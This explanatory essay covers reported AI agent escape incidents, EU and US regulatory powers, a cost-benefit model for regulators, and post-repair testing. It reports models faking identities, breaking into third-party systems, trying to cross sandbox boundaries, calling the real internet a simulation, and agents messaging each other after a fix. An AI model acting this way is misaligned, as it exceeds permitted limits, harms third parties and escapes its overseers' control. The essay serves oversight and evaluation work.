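Anthropic also built a simulated hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs. The 82% figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so chance cannot explain the gap between Mythos 5 and the newer models, though it could easily explain the gap between 31% and 33%.

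The result shows that the original incident was not a fluke. It does not give the rate of harm in real use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often such conditions arise. If one real run in 100,000 involved an impossible task with unclear limits, and the model behaved as it did in the simulation, about eight runs per million would be harmful. If one run in 1,000 involved such a task, 820 per million would be. A company could find out how often these tasks occur by searching its usage logs for them.

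Another difficulty is that in every run where a model caused severe harm, its reasoning treated the situation as fake in some way, and it was fake. Some of these runs might therefore have ended differently in the real world. The Mythos 5 incident is a reason not to count on that difference, because the model also called the real internet a simulation.

Failing to reproduce a behaviour is weaker evidence than reproducing it. In a simplified version of OpenAI's incident, none of Anthropic's released models attacked a simulated Hugging Face. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks it could pass by cheating attacked it in 38% of runs. This makes cheating in training a plausible cause of such attacks, but the test did not include OpenAI's model, so it does not show that cheating in training caused OpenAI's incident.

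To see how widely the problem applied, the researchers gave models software, data and operations tasks that were impossible without crossing a sandbox boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, so the problem also occurs outside hacking exercises. Anthropic's chart shows an older model, Sonnet 4.6, trying to escape in 70% of runs, although Anthropic states that Mythos 5 did worse than its other released models in all the replications. A regulator that restricted only Mythos 5 would have missed the same problem in Sonnet 4.6.

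### Powers to demand answers

The EU can compel developers to answer some of the questions that METR and Redwood had to leave out. The AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that Article 91 lets the European Commission require documents and other information from a developer by a set deadline, with possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can itself evaluate the model under Article 92. Fines for breaching the Act can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

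The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq gives it as the 29th. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

The European Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss models escaping control. The next week, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which relayed the Euronews report without verifying it, both companies had volunteered documents that the AI Office judged insufficient.

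On 6 November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). In such cases, a demand for information is of limited use unless the regulator can also require a search of the logs.

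The companies' replies arrived on 24 November. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It has not fined either company over the incidents.

Any proceedings may depend on whether the Act covers a model during testing, since it exempts some research. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official argues that the Act does not apply during testing but does apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Another possible argument, according to Bloomberg, is that the incidents show a failure to assess risks during internal research. This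 argument would be more useful for prevention because the duty to assess risks would apply before an agent escapes. The AI Office would still need enough experts to use its powers. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

American powers are weaker and more scattered. The federal practices for control incidents are voluntary, and California's maximum fine of $1 million for each failure to report is much smaller than the EU's. Virkkunen said that several states were already investigating the incidents. State attorneys general can generally demand documents when they suspect that someone has broken laws such as those on consumer protection, but an agent's escape from a test may not break any of these laws.

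### Weighing false alarms against missed dangers

A regulator often has to act before an investigation is complete. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, and L the harm it would cause over the next year if nobody acted. A response costs C and would prevent a share e of the harm. If the alarm is false, acting wastes C. If the danger is real, failing to act allows avoidable harm of e × L. On average, a response is worthwhile if

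p × e × L > C, or p > C / (e × L).

If several responses pass this test, the regulator should choose the one with the largest value of p × e × L − C. The table shows this value for an invented case in which agents may be breaking into other companies' systems and L is $1 billion. The last three columns give the average net benefit in millions of dollars.

| Response | Cost | Harm prevented | p = 2% | p = 10% | p = 80% |
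|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information and closer monitoring | $1 million | 10% | 1 | 9 | 79 |
| Block the agents' internet access | $20 million | 70% | −6 | 50 | 540 |
| Suspend the product | $200 million | 95% | −181 | −105 | 560 |

The regulator's best choice is to demand information if p is between 1% and about 3%, block internet access if p is between about 3% and 72%, and suspend the product if p is above 72%. It does not need to believe that the danger is likely before it takes a precaution with fairly small downsides.

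Suppose that p, the probability that the danger is real, is 10% and the regulator can order a replication test. The test would reproduce the behaviour 80% of the time if the danger is real and 10% of the time if it is not. A positive result would raise p to about 47%, and the regulator should keep the block. A negative result would lower p to about 2.4%, and the regulator should lift the block and only demand information.

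If the test takes a month, the net benefit depends on what the regulator does in the meantime. The estimates here leave out the price of the test and treat harms and costs as spread evenly over the year. Demanding information during the test and then following the result has an average net benefit of about $50 million, no better than blocking access all year without a test. Blocking access during the test and then following the result gives about $53 million.

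The calculation is much less helpful for catastrophes. If L were $100 billion, suspension would be the best choice whenever p exceeded 0.7%, and nobody can estimate such small probabilities reliably. The regulator might then repeatedly suspend products on weak evidence, at $200 million each time. Companies that expected a suspension after every honest report would also report less, and C should include the loss of that reporting. In such cases the regulator should prefer restrictions it can lift within days, and should state in advance what evidence would lead it to lift them.

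### Testing the repair and the next model

OpenAI restarted its evaluations on 7 July 2026, after replacing the server and working on the flaw that had given agents administrator access. By the next day, agents were exchanging messages through the new installation. A supervised trial with many agents and some impossible tasks might have revealed that agents could still communicate before the full restart.

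Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and resumed them with new rules. It asks testers to confirm before each evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, to check that every task has a solution, and to monitor runs as they happen. Prompts should forbid internet use rather than claim that there is no internet. Anthropic has also added its simulated scenarios to the tests it runs before every release. It had never tested models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Its newer models still caused severe harm in about a third of runs, so the models are not fully fixed.

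Invented scenarios may look artificial to a model, so a developer can also build tests from real use, as OpenAI did when it had unreleased models continue earlier ChatGPT conversations. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from these tests tracked the real rates fairly well overall but badly underestimated calculator hacking. The method therefore seems good at showing which known problems will be common, but a low forecast for any one problem doesn't guarantee that it will be rare.

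After a repair, a regulator could ask for a similar test using conversations in which the old model failed, cut off just before the failure. The developer should run both the old and the repaired model on these conversations, because a model's answers vary from run to run. If the repaired model fails in 150 of 500 conversations, the failure rate seems to have dropped from 100% to 30%, but the old model might also fail in only 150 if it ran again. The developer should also keep these conversations out of training, because the repaired model could otherwise learn to handle them without improving on other cases.

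Replaying old failures will not reveal new ones, so the developer also needs a random sample of recent conversations, large enough to detect the rarest failure it wants to rule out. Tests for agents are harder to build because the developer has to simulate the websites and tools they use. The developer could release an agent to a small group of users first and compare its failure rate with the forecast before releasing it to everyone.
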